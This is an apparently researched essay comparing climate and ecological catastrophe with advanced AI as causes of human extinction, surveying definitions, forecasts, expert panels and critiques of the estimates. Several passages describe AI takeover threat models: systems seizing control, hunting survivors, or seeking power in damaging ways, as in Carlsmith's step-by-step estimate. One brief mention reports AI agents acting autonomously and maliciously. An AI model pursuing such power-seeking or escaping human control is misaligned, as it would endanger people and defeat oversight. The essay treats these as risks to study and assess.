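# Environmental catastrophe and AI as threats to human survival: how likely each is to cause extinction, and whether survivors could repopulate the Earth

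## What is being compared: extinction, collapse and recovery

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Research on its possible causes covers a fairly short list of hazards, including asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Climate change and AI have both drawn stark public warnings. António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, has called climate change an "existential threat". Kemp, Xu and colleagues mention this phrase in *Climate Endgame* (2022), where they complain that the field's vocabulary is unclear. In 2023 many eminent AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as the philosopher Toby Ord recalls in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024).

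Warnings like these do not specify how many people would die. A disaster that killed 99% of the world's population would be far worse than any in recorded history, but about 80 million people would survive, roughly the population of Germany today. Evidence that a hazard could kill billions therefore does not by itself show that it could kill everyone. If some people did survive, humanity's future would depend heavily on whether they could feed themselves, raise children and eventually repopulate the planet.

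### Terms

Extinction in the strict sense leaves nobody alive. Some forecasting studies relax this and count any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which nobody ever recovers or a world in which people live permanently under the control of machines. Ord's one-in-ten guess for AI over a century is for existential catastrophe, so it includes some futures in which people survive. Luke Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects that Ord defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's "potential" without saying what that potential is, which makes it hard to test any hazard against the definition. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason to use the stricter term, extinction, wherever the evidence allows.

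A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that stops short of extinction, but definitions differ on how many people must die. In several forecasts, the minimum is the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Kemp and colleagues require the loss of 25%, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and call a 10% loss "decimation". They admit that the thresholds are partly arbitrary. They chose 10% because losses of that size have happened before, and 25% to mark a loss without precedent.

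Civilisational collapse means the worldwide failure of government and of industrial food, water and power supply. This definition doesn't specify a death toll, and there are many others. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security, which could happen in a single country. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a much stricter definition, the loss of the ability to make most industrial technology, and Kemp criticises him for departing so far from common usage. Readers who apply MacAskill's definition to the word "collapse" in a climate paper will find the paper more alarming than it was meant to be.

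Recolonisation means that survivors spread back across the habitable Earth and their numbers grow again. This does not require industry, since people had settled every continent except Antarctica long before industrialisation.

The distances between these terms are easiest to see as numbers of survivors, taking a round world population of eight billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | What the outcome counts as |
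|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 billion | Global catastrophe in several forecasts; "decimation" for Kemp and colleagues |
| 25% | 6 billion | Global catastrophe for Kemp and colleagues, if food and other critical systems also fail |
| 99% | 80 million | Global catastrophe |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Global catastrophe |
| 99.99994% | 5,000 | The edge of extinction in some forecasting studies |
| 100% | None | Extinction |

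Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 10% of people. Such a catastrophe could leave 7.2 billion people alive. A newspaper that reported the forecast as a 5% chance of "wiping out humanity" would be applying the forecaster's number to a far worse event.

### The two kinds of hazard

Environmental catastrophe is broader than global warming. Kemp treats the climate as one of nine "planetary boundaries", limits on how much people can disrupt the systems that keep the Earth stable. The other eight include the loss of species and ecosystems, ocean acidification, freshwater use and ozone depletion. Environmental catastrophe also includes abrupt cooling after a volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. In each case, material thrown into the upper atmosphere blocks sunlight, crops fail, and hunger threatens people far from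 the original event.

The important distinction among AI threats is between misuse and takeover. In misuse, people use AI to do more harm than they could alone, for instance when a terrorist group uses it to help design a pathogen. In a takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. Even if both killed the same number of people in the first month, what followed could differ greatly. Terrorists have little control over a virus once they release it, whereas AI systems that had taken over might search for survivors. But the AI systems might also have no interest in killing people, so takeover and extinction need separate estimates.

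### From catastrophe to extinction

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three barriers that a hazard has to pass before it kills everyone. People may prevent the catastrophe, they may contain it before it becomes global, or some of them may live through it. The authors assign a probability to the failure of each barrier, with the second and third conditional on the failures before them, and multiply the three together. If the first two are merged, the chain is short:

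P(extinction) = P(global catastrophe) × P(too few survive, given that catastrophe)

"Too few" means too few to last, since a remnant can be so small that inbreeding or bad luck finishes it.

One more factor enters if survivors hold on but never rebuild. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, present the work of a researcher who separated two routes to extinction after a collapse. In the direct route, perhaps 99.99% of people die and the rest follow fairly soon. In the indirect one, humanity persists for hundreds or thousands of years without regaining modern technology, until an asteroid or a supervolcano catches it defenceless. Rodriguez thinks both unlikely. Still, the possibility of permanent failure has to go somewhere in the sum. Writing *e* for the chance that too few survive a global catastrophe, and *r* for the chance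 that adequate numbers survive it but never rebuild, the chance of an existential catastrophe by these routes is:

P(global catastrophe) × [*e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*]

Some invented figures show how much hangs on *r*. Let hazard A have a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and let *e* be 1 in 10,000. Hazard B has only a 5% chance of causing one, but its *e* is 1 in 2. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 50,000 from A and 1 in 40 from B, which makes B 1,250 times as dangerous. Now set *r* at 5% for both. The chance of an existential catastrophe comes to about 1.0% for A and 2.6% for B. Nearly all of the gap has gone, although neither hazard has become any better or worse at killing everyone. Two people who disagree about whether A or B is the greater threat may really be disagreeing about whether survivors would recover. (For AI the formula leaves something out, because a takeover could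 end humanity's prospects without any mass death at all.)

For the environment, the dispute is mostly about *e*. Researchers differ over how likely a global catastrophe is, but it is harder to explain how one would kill the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a disaster can kill everyone directly only if it strikes everywhere people could be, travels with them as a germ does, or comes from someone trying to reach them all. Heat and famine fit none of these well, so they would have to cause extinction indirectly, by making the planet unable to support people or by destroying some ability that people need in the long run. Kemp concedes that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could go that far, and adds that the same is true of every suspected cause of extinction.

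For AI, the dispute begins earlier, with whether AI systems will ever be able and inclined to take control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. People who accept that a takeover is possible then disagree about *e*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explains that he began his study with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues in reply that humans would probably never regain control once they lost it, so an AI would be under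 no pressure to kill everyone quickly. This differs from a volcanic winter, which survivors can hope to outlast, but the argument assumes that the AI would want everyone dead or would at some point find their deaths convenient.

### Four positions

Ord thinks AI is by far the larger threat, and his best guesses put its risk a hundred times higher than that of climate change. MacAskill also considers AI the larger threat, and finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to civilisational collapse. Kemp thinks both answered an easier question than the one they had posed. In his view, Ord showed that warming would leave part of the Earth habitable, and MacAskill showed that it would leave large-scale farming possible, but neither result rules out warming causing extinction indirectly.

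*Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and his co-authors, argues that the worst climate outcomes are "dangerously underexplored", so there is little support for confidence that the risk is low. It does not offer a competing estimate. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) agrees that such outcomes deserve study but replies that scientific and public discussion already gives them a great deal of attention. Kemp and his co-authors maintained in their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that these outcomes are neglected.

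Sceptics doubt that either threat is likely to kill everyone. Vermeer starts from this view on AI because reaching every human being would be so difficult. David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, describes the estimates that often support work on existential risk as "pessimistically high", and questions whether pessimism helps the case for that work even if it is right.

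A fourth group, researchers who study systemic risk, doubts the value of comparing hazards with one another. "No single hazard is an existential risk", Kemp writes, because the outcome depends on how fragile a society is when the hazard strikes and on how it responds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues keep separate hazards in their scheme but also include "risk factors", conditions that weaken the defences against many dangers at once. They give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at a different airport had diverted planes there, and the crowding had put the usual separate taxi route out of use, but neither would have killed those passengers alone.

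### Why the last one per cent matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the best-known reason for distinguishing extinction from mass death. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. His reason was that killing the last 1% would also prevent all later human history. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If all of that possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second.

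The argument does not depend on one theory of value. Classical utilitarians, who care about total happiness, would count the lost happiness of all the people who never got to live. Others think total happiness matters little in itself and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would count the loss of future achievements, which Parfit expected to be the highest.

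He took for granted, however, that the surviving 1% would recover. If those 80 million people were bound to die out, or never to rebuild, the war that killed 99% would be nearly as bad as the war that killed everyone. How much worse extinction would be therefore depends on how likely survivors are to repopulate the Earth and rebuild, which is a question for demography and history as much as for ethics.

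The size of the future at stake also depends on the other dangers ahead. In the simplest case of a model that Thorstad's 2022 paper extends, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *x*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *x*)/*x*, which shrinks quickly as *x* grows. Removing all of the risk from the present century only adds exactly *v*, the value of one century, however large *x* was. People who think the danger is high in every century thus have less reason than they suppose to treat survival through this one as overwhelmingly important. They can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next hundred years or so, but then they need to explain why it would fall. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad adds that such calculations often ignore this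 background risk, and that correcting the error substantially lowers the value of prevention.

Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres also object that a preoccupation with extinction slights the victims of present disasters, many of them poor or indigenous. This worry has some force, because on Parfit's scale a famine that killed 100 million people would matter very little compared with even a small change in the odds of extinction, and Kemp and colleagues expect the most vulnerable states and communities to go on suffering most as the world warms. The conflict is milder for climate policy, since cutting emissions protects people today as well as their descendants, partly by reducing air pollution. It is sharper where money for remote dangers would otherwise go to relief.

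In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp (2024) propose separating the study of extinction risk from the ethics of extinction, because a definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values. Researchers could then estimate how likely a disaster is to kill everyone without first agreeing on how bad that would be.

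## What experts and forecasters say about the likelihoods

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Most published figures come from asking people, either specialists in a hazard or people with a good record of predicting other things. The figures are hard to compare because the questions differ. Some are about the death of everyone, others are about the death of a tenth of humanity, and many combine extinction with a permanent loss of control to machines. Nearly all the estimates are about AI, and the few for climate change and ecological breakdown come mostly from one philosopher.

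### The 2008 survey and Ord's table

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford ran an early, informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from all causes before 2100 was 19%. According to Rose Hadshar's later comparison of AI forecasts, the survey put the chance that "superintelligent AI" would kill a billion people at 5%, and the chance that it would cause extinction also at 5%. Taken literally, these answers mean that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about global catastrophe, so they probably worried about it more than most academics did.

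Ord's table, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, is much better known. It gives his personal estimates for the following hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
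| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

The first two rows, climate change and other environmental damage, add up to about 1 in 500, so his estimate for AI is about fifty times as high. But these are estimates of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that people survive. His estimate of the chance of extinction would therefore be at most 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 10 for AI. The table doesn't show how much lower those estimates would be.

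It is also unclear what "unaligned AI" covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, distinguishes AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that try to obey but make a disastrous mistake and those that faithfully serve a malicious owner. Ord concentrates on an AI seizing control but also mentions the other dangers, and the commentary leaves unresolved whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them.

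The same commentary questions the second row, "other environmental damage", which covers threats such as overpopulation, exhausted resources and the loss of species. Ord rates it as dangerous as nuclear war and ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics. The commentator suspected that this was too high but admitted to having no real argument. There is so little evidence on ecological breakdown that a reader who doubts Ord's estimate can offer little more than another intuition.

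Ord warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which the commentary called surprisingly confident. A reader replied that Ord may have rounded to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 316, roughly three times the lower figure, so an error of more than a factor of three would have changed the rounded estimate. On this reading, Ord was claiming only that the estimates have the right order of magnitude. Whether anyone can know even that much about AI or ecological collapse is open to doubt.

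Ord revisited the table in February 2024. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst pathway and partly because climate scientists had become more confident that a doubling of carbon dioxide would not cause extreme warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, while developments in AI and pandemics had raised the risk in some ways and lowered it in others. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were so heavily rounded and none had moved very far. With that much rounding, the risk from climate change could halve and still be listed as 1 in 1,000.

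### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get better estimates by having 169 participants debate. Roughly half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting contest run by an American intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

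The participants worked through four stages, in which they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Prizes went to those whose arguments improved other people's forecasts. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because no one would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about the distant future. Under this method, participants also predict what the other participants will answer, and those who predict best earn the most.

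According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar sets out the figures by cause, which are more useful for comparing hazards.

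| Cause, by 2100 | Median for catastrophe | Median for extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI specialists) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens (superforecasters) | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Other natural events (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
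| Any cause (superforecasters) | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The last column is a rough estimate of *e*, the chance that too few people survive a global catastrophe. It is rough because one median divided by another may not match any single person's view. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. They evidently believed that a nuclear war would leave survivors and were much less sure that an AI would. They still doubted that AI would cause extinction, and a common reason in their written arguments was the difficulty of reaching the last few thousand people.

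No row gives the chance that climate change would kill everyone, because the tournament did not ask for it. Its climate questions covered temperatures and technologies such as hydrogen production and carbon capture. The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural events add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. The rest cannot be assigned to climate change and ecological breakdown, because the organisers asked for the total as a separate question, and medians from separate questions need not add up. The row for other natural events comes closest to one kind of environmental catastrophe, the abrupt cooling that follows a large impact or eruption. For that row, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 23,000.

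Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants tried to persuade each other over four months of discussion, but neither side's views changed materially. They think this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation in a field where they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

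The cause may be simpler. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, recalls noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. The discussion had to cover 59 questions, which left little time for the few that mattered most. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress in AI was the kind of hype they had seen before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

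Some of the gap also reflects who took part. According to the full report, about 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, or unusually worried. On the other hand, the participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk, which could mean they were better forecasters. But their advantage came mainly from predicting the answers of other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

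After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. On the same assumption, their medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The specialists' median for 2100 thus fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, and for 2200 it was little more than twice as high. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how quickly its dangers will follow. Both groups also thought AI should get the largest share of any small increase in spending on existential risk.

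### How the forecasts have fared

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, none of them about mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions with events. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

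By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster and specialist expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes that year, respectively, but they removed about 0.01 million.

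The more accurate half of the participants did not agree about extinction. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no significant correlation with their views of long-run risk. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Their median forecasts were considerably more accurate than their individual ones, which is a reason to prefer group figures to any one person's.

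A forecaster who gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened within three years may well have underestimated other things that AI could do. But expecting faster progress would not have been enough to make the superforecasters agree with the specialists, since most superforecasters stayed near 1% even when told to assume AGI by 2070.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Institute has since set up a standing panel, which answers new questions every month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods in the field, suggests that asking the same people repeatedly, as the Institute does, may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. It also warns that expert surveys in general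 suffer from selection bias and are sensitive to how a question is framed.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel considered the risk of AI causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

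| By the end of | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, assuming rapid AI progress. The Institute also calculated the share of each expert's total risk estimate that came from AI. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. The panel therefore rated AI as about twice as dangerous as climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and all other hazards combined if progress is rapid, but less dangerous than them if it is slow. In the rapid case, the remaining five or so percentage points would cover environmental catastrophe, war and disease together, and the survey does not break them down by hazard.

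Some panellists doubted that such a division makes sense, because they expected AI to play a part in almost every route to catastrophe, whether by helping someone make a weapon or by destabilising a government. Others regarded nuclear war and pandemics as substantial dangers in their own right. If AI had helped to design a plague, the first group would presumably count it as an AI catastrophe, but the second might not.

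The panel's figures are not forecasts of extinction. If 18% to 25% of AI catastrophes would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, as forecasts from the 2022 tournament suggest, the panel's 10% implies an extinction risk of about 2%, and its 2% implies one of less than 0.5%. This calculation is crude because it combines answers from different people in different years, but it is a better guide to extinction risk than the panel's figures alone.

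#### Which world has arrived?

The panel's two figures for 2100 differ by a factor of five, so it matters which scenario the world now resembles. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* reproduces the full text of the slow scenario, as the Institute worded it in 2025. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI rarely produces new and workable solutions to difficult problems, and genuine scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. That description is already out of date, at least in mathematics. In 2025 the median panellist gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

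The rapid scenario requires much more than mathematics. AI would have to outperform any human software engineer, develop new cures for cancer, write prize-winning novels and match people at physical work. A mathematical proof is not evidence that robots can do that physical work. Still, AI has advanced much faster than the slow scenario describes, so the 2% figure applies to a scenario that looks less likely now than when the panel answered.

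The critique that reproduces the scenario made the opposite complaint in 2025. It argued that even the "slow" option assumed a great deal of progress, and that giving people who expected AI to stall no option could anchor respondents to high expectations. A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to pick the scenario that best matched their view, and that a few thought the slow one had already happened. The complaint about optimism is much less convincing now, but the concern about anchoring still holds because the scenarios people read can influence the probabilities they give.

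#### Lower thresholds, higher numbers

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median member of the public gave 35%. The estimates of 1% and 5% for a catastrophe by the same date are much lower, which suggests how quickly probabilities fall as the threshold for harm rises.

The word "catastrophic" can refer to very different levels of harm. In another 2026 survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts respond anonymously and revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its results aren't directly comparable with the panel's 1% by 2030, which used a threshold of about 800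 million deaths. In the MIT survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights, according to the University of Queensland's announcement of the study (2026). The experts expected modest precautions to cut the number of risks above 10% from 18 to 5.

### Researchers, safety specialists and language models

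In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues carried out the largest survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates from the same data that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

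The 5% median is for "extinction or disempowerment", so it includes futures in which people survive without power over their own affairs, though many people quote it as the chance that AI will kill everyone. The question also sets no deadline. The median for extinction alone should be 5% or less, since nobody can consistently think extinction more likely than "extinction or disempowerment". Surveying AI researchers may also skew the estimate. They know the technology, which may make them more aware of its problems, but people who thought it likely to end in disaster would be less inclined to make it their career.

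People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the figures cover every cause. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely. These people have thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone else, but many of them entered the field because they already believed the danger was great, so their answers are much better evidence of what the field believes than of how great the danger is.

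In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put an adapted version of the researchers' question to the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate beforehand was between 40% and 60%. This was about ten times the researchers' figure, which suggests how strongly self-selection can affect an audience's views. Afterwards the median was between 60% and 80%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

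The two surveys also differed in ways other than selection. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. The audience chose from ranges, whereas the researchers had written their own numbers. The first range, "under 5%", grouped all small probabilities together. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the book, so some listeners may have felt that a higher answer was expected.

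On 6 November 2026, Kauk collected answers to the researchers' question from 241 language models (AI systems that produce text) by 33 developers, asking five times at each available setting. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. In almost nine in ten answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

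The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including surveys of experts, and so do not provide 241 independent opinions. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. Shared sources do not as easily explain why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. These models may understand the danger better, or their developers may have trained them to express more caution. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

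### Disputes over the numbers

Several critics think the best-known figures are far too high. Thorstad has argued that Ord's numbers for climate change and engineered pandemics go well beyond the evidence for them. Ord's estimate for nuclear war shows why someone might think so. He put the risk at 1 in 1,000, yet in his 2024 talk he said that there was no known scientific pathway by which a war with present arsenals would lead to extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. His estimate must be mostly an allowance for things nobody has thought of, and the same seems true of his figure for climate change. Such an allowance is reasonable, but there is little evidence to determine its size, so a critic who preferred 1 in 100,000 would be hard to refute.

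Kemp and his co-authors would answer that scientists have barely studied the worst climate outcomes, so the lack of a known pathway is weak evidence that none exists. This is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it is not a reason to prefer 1 in 1,000 to the smaller figure.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary even more. Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Ord's estimate for the same outcome and period is 10%, which is 20,000 times as high. Forecasters within the 2022 tournament also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Their individual forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% at each end and a few people who answered exactly zero.

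There is also a statistical reason to suspect that the largest estimates are too high. If someone makes rough guesses about a dozen hazards and ranks them, the guess at the top is likely to be one that erred on the high side, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. This justifies some reduction in the estimate for AI, which heads most lists, but the right amount depends on how large the errors are, which nobody knows.

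More awkwardly still, people's estimates of small probabilities can depend on the format in which they answer. In a survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5%. It asked others for odds in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as a death by lightning, and the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. People answering in percentages seem to choose numbers between 1 and 99, and the examples of rare events probably pushed the other group towards tiny probabilities.

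A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting on the Institute's announcement of the tournament, expected the effect to be smaller among its participants, because the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal. Both points are reasonable. Until someone repeats the experiment with specialists and superforecasters, a figure such as 0.38% should carry much wider margins of error than its two decimal places suggest.

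The most radical objection is that such numbers have no meaning. A weather forecaster who says 30% on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. Nobody can do this for extinction, which could happen only once and would leave no one to check the forecast. A reader of *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* concluded that it makes no sense to call one of Ord's figures accurate or inaccurate, and that one can at best test his judgement on other events and hope that it carries over. A similar test in the tournament showed that success on short-range questions gave no guidance about whose long-range estimates to trust. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict unprecedented events.

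Defenders make a modest claim for the numbers, which is that they let people see where they disagree. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the danger from AI by 2070 is a good example, because he built it from separate steps. As Hadshar sets them out, he gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of planning and acting strategically, and 80% that there will be strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% to the proposition that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% to some of the dangerous ones then seeking power in ways that do great damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them:

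0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

The result is a chance of about 14% that AI will do damage on that scale. Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%, because a damaging attempt to gain power might still fail or stop short of disempowering everyone. Someone who halved each of the first four probabilities would get less than 1% instead of 14%, without rejecting any step outright. That person and Carlsmith could then argue about whether safe AI is so much harder to build, a question engineers can investigate.

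## What official and academic risk assessments conclude

Risk assessments compare the published evidence on several hazards, whereas forecasting surveys collect people's judgements. Most are done because a government, a journal or a foundation wants to know which hazards to prepare for. Four assessments published since 2024 cover both environmental threats and AI. Three of them consider extinction, and none of the three names climate change as a direct cause of it this century. They differ much more on AI, partly because they address different questions.

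### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 the medical journal *The Lancet* published the findings of its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of dozens of experts. One of its two chairs, the health economist Christopher Murray, traces its origins in Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026) to the time when the COVID-19 pandemic was easing and Russia invaded Ukraine. People in global health were worrying about disease, climate and war, and he wondered whether those were the right three threats to focus on. *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), the announcement by Murray's institute, IHME, said the commission would examine pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections, along with any other threats that emerged, but did not mention AI. Murray recalls that AI was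 on the commissioners' list from their first discussions, and that it caused "a lot of giggling".

The Lancet Commission counted as a threat any large cause of future ill health that policy could reduce. For each threat, it compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one between 2025 and 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. It measured the gap in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that a billion DALYs is about twice the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic.

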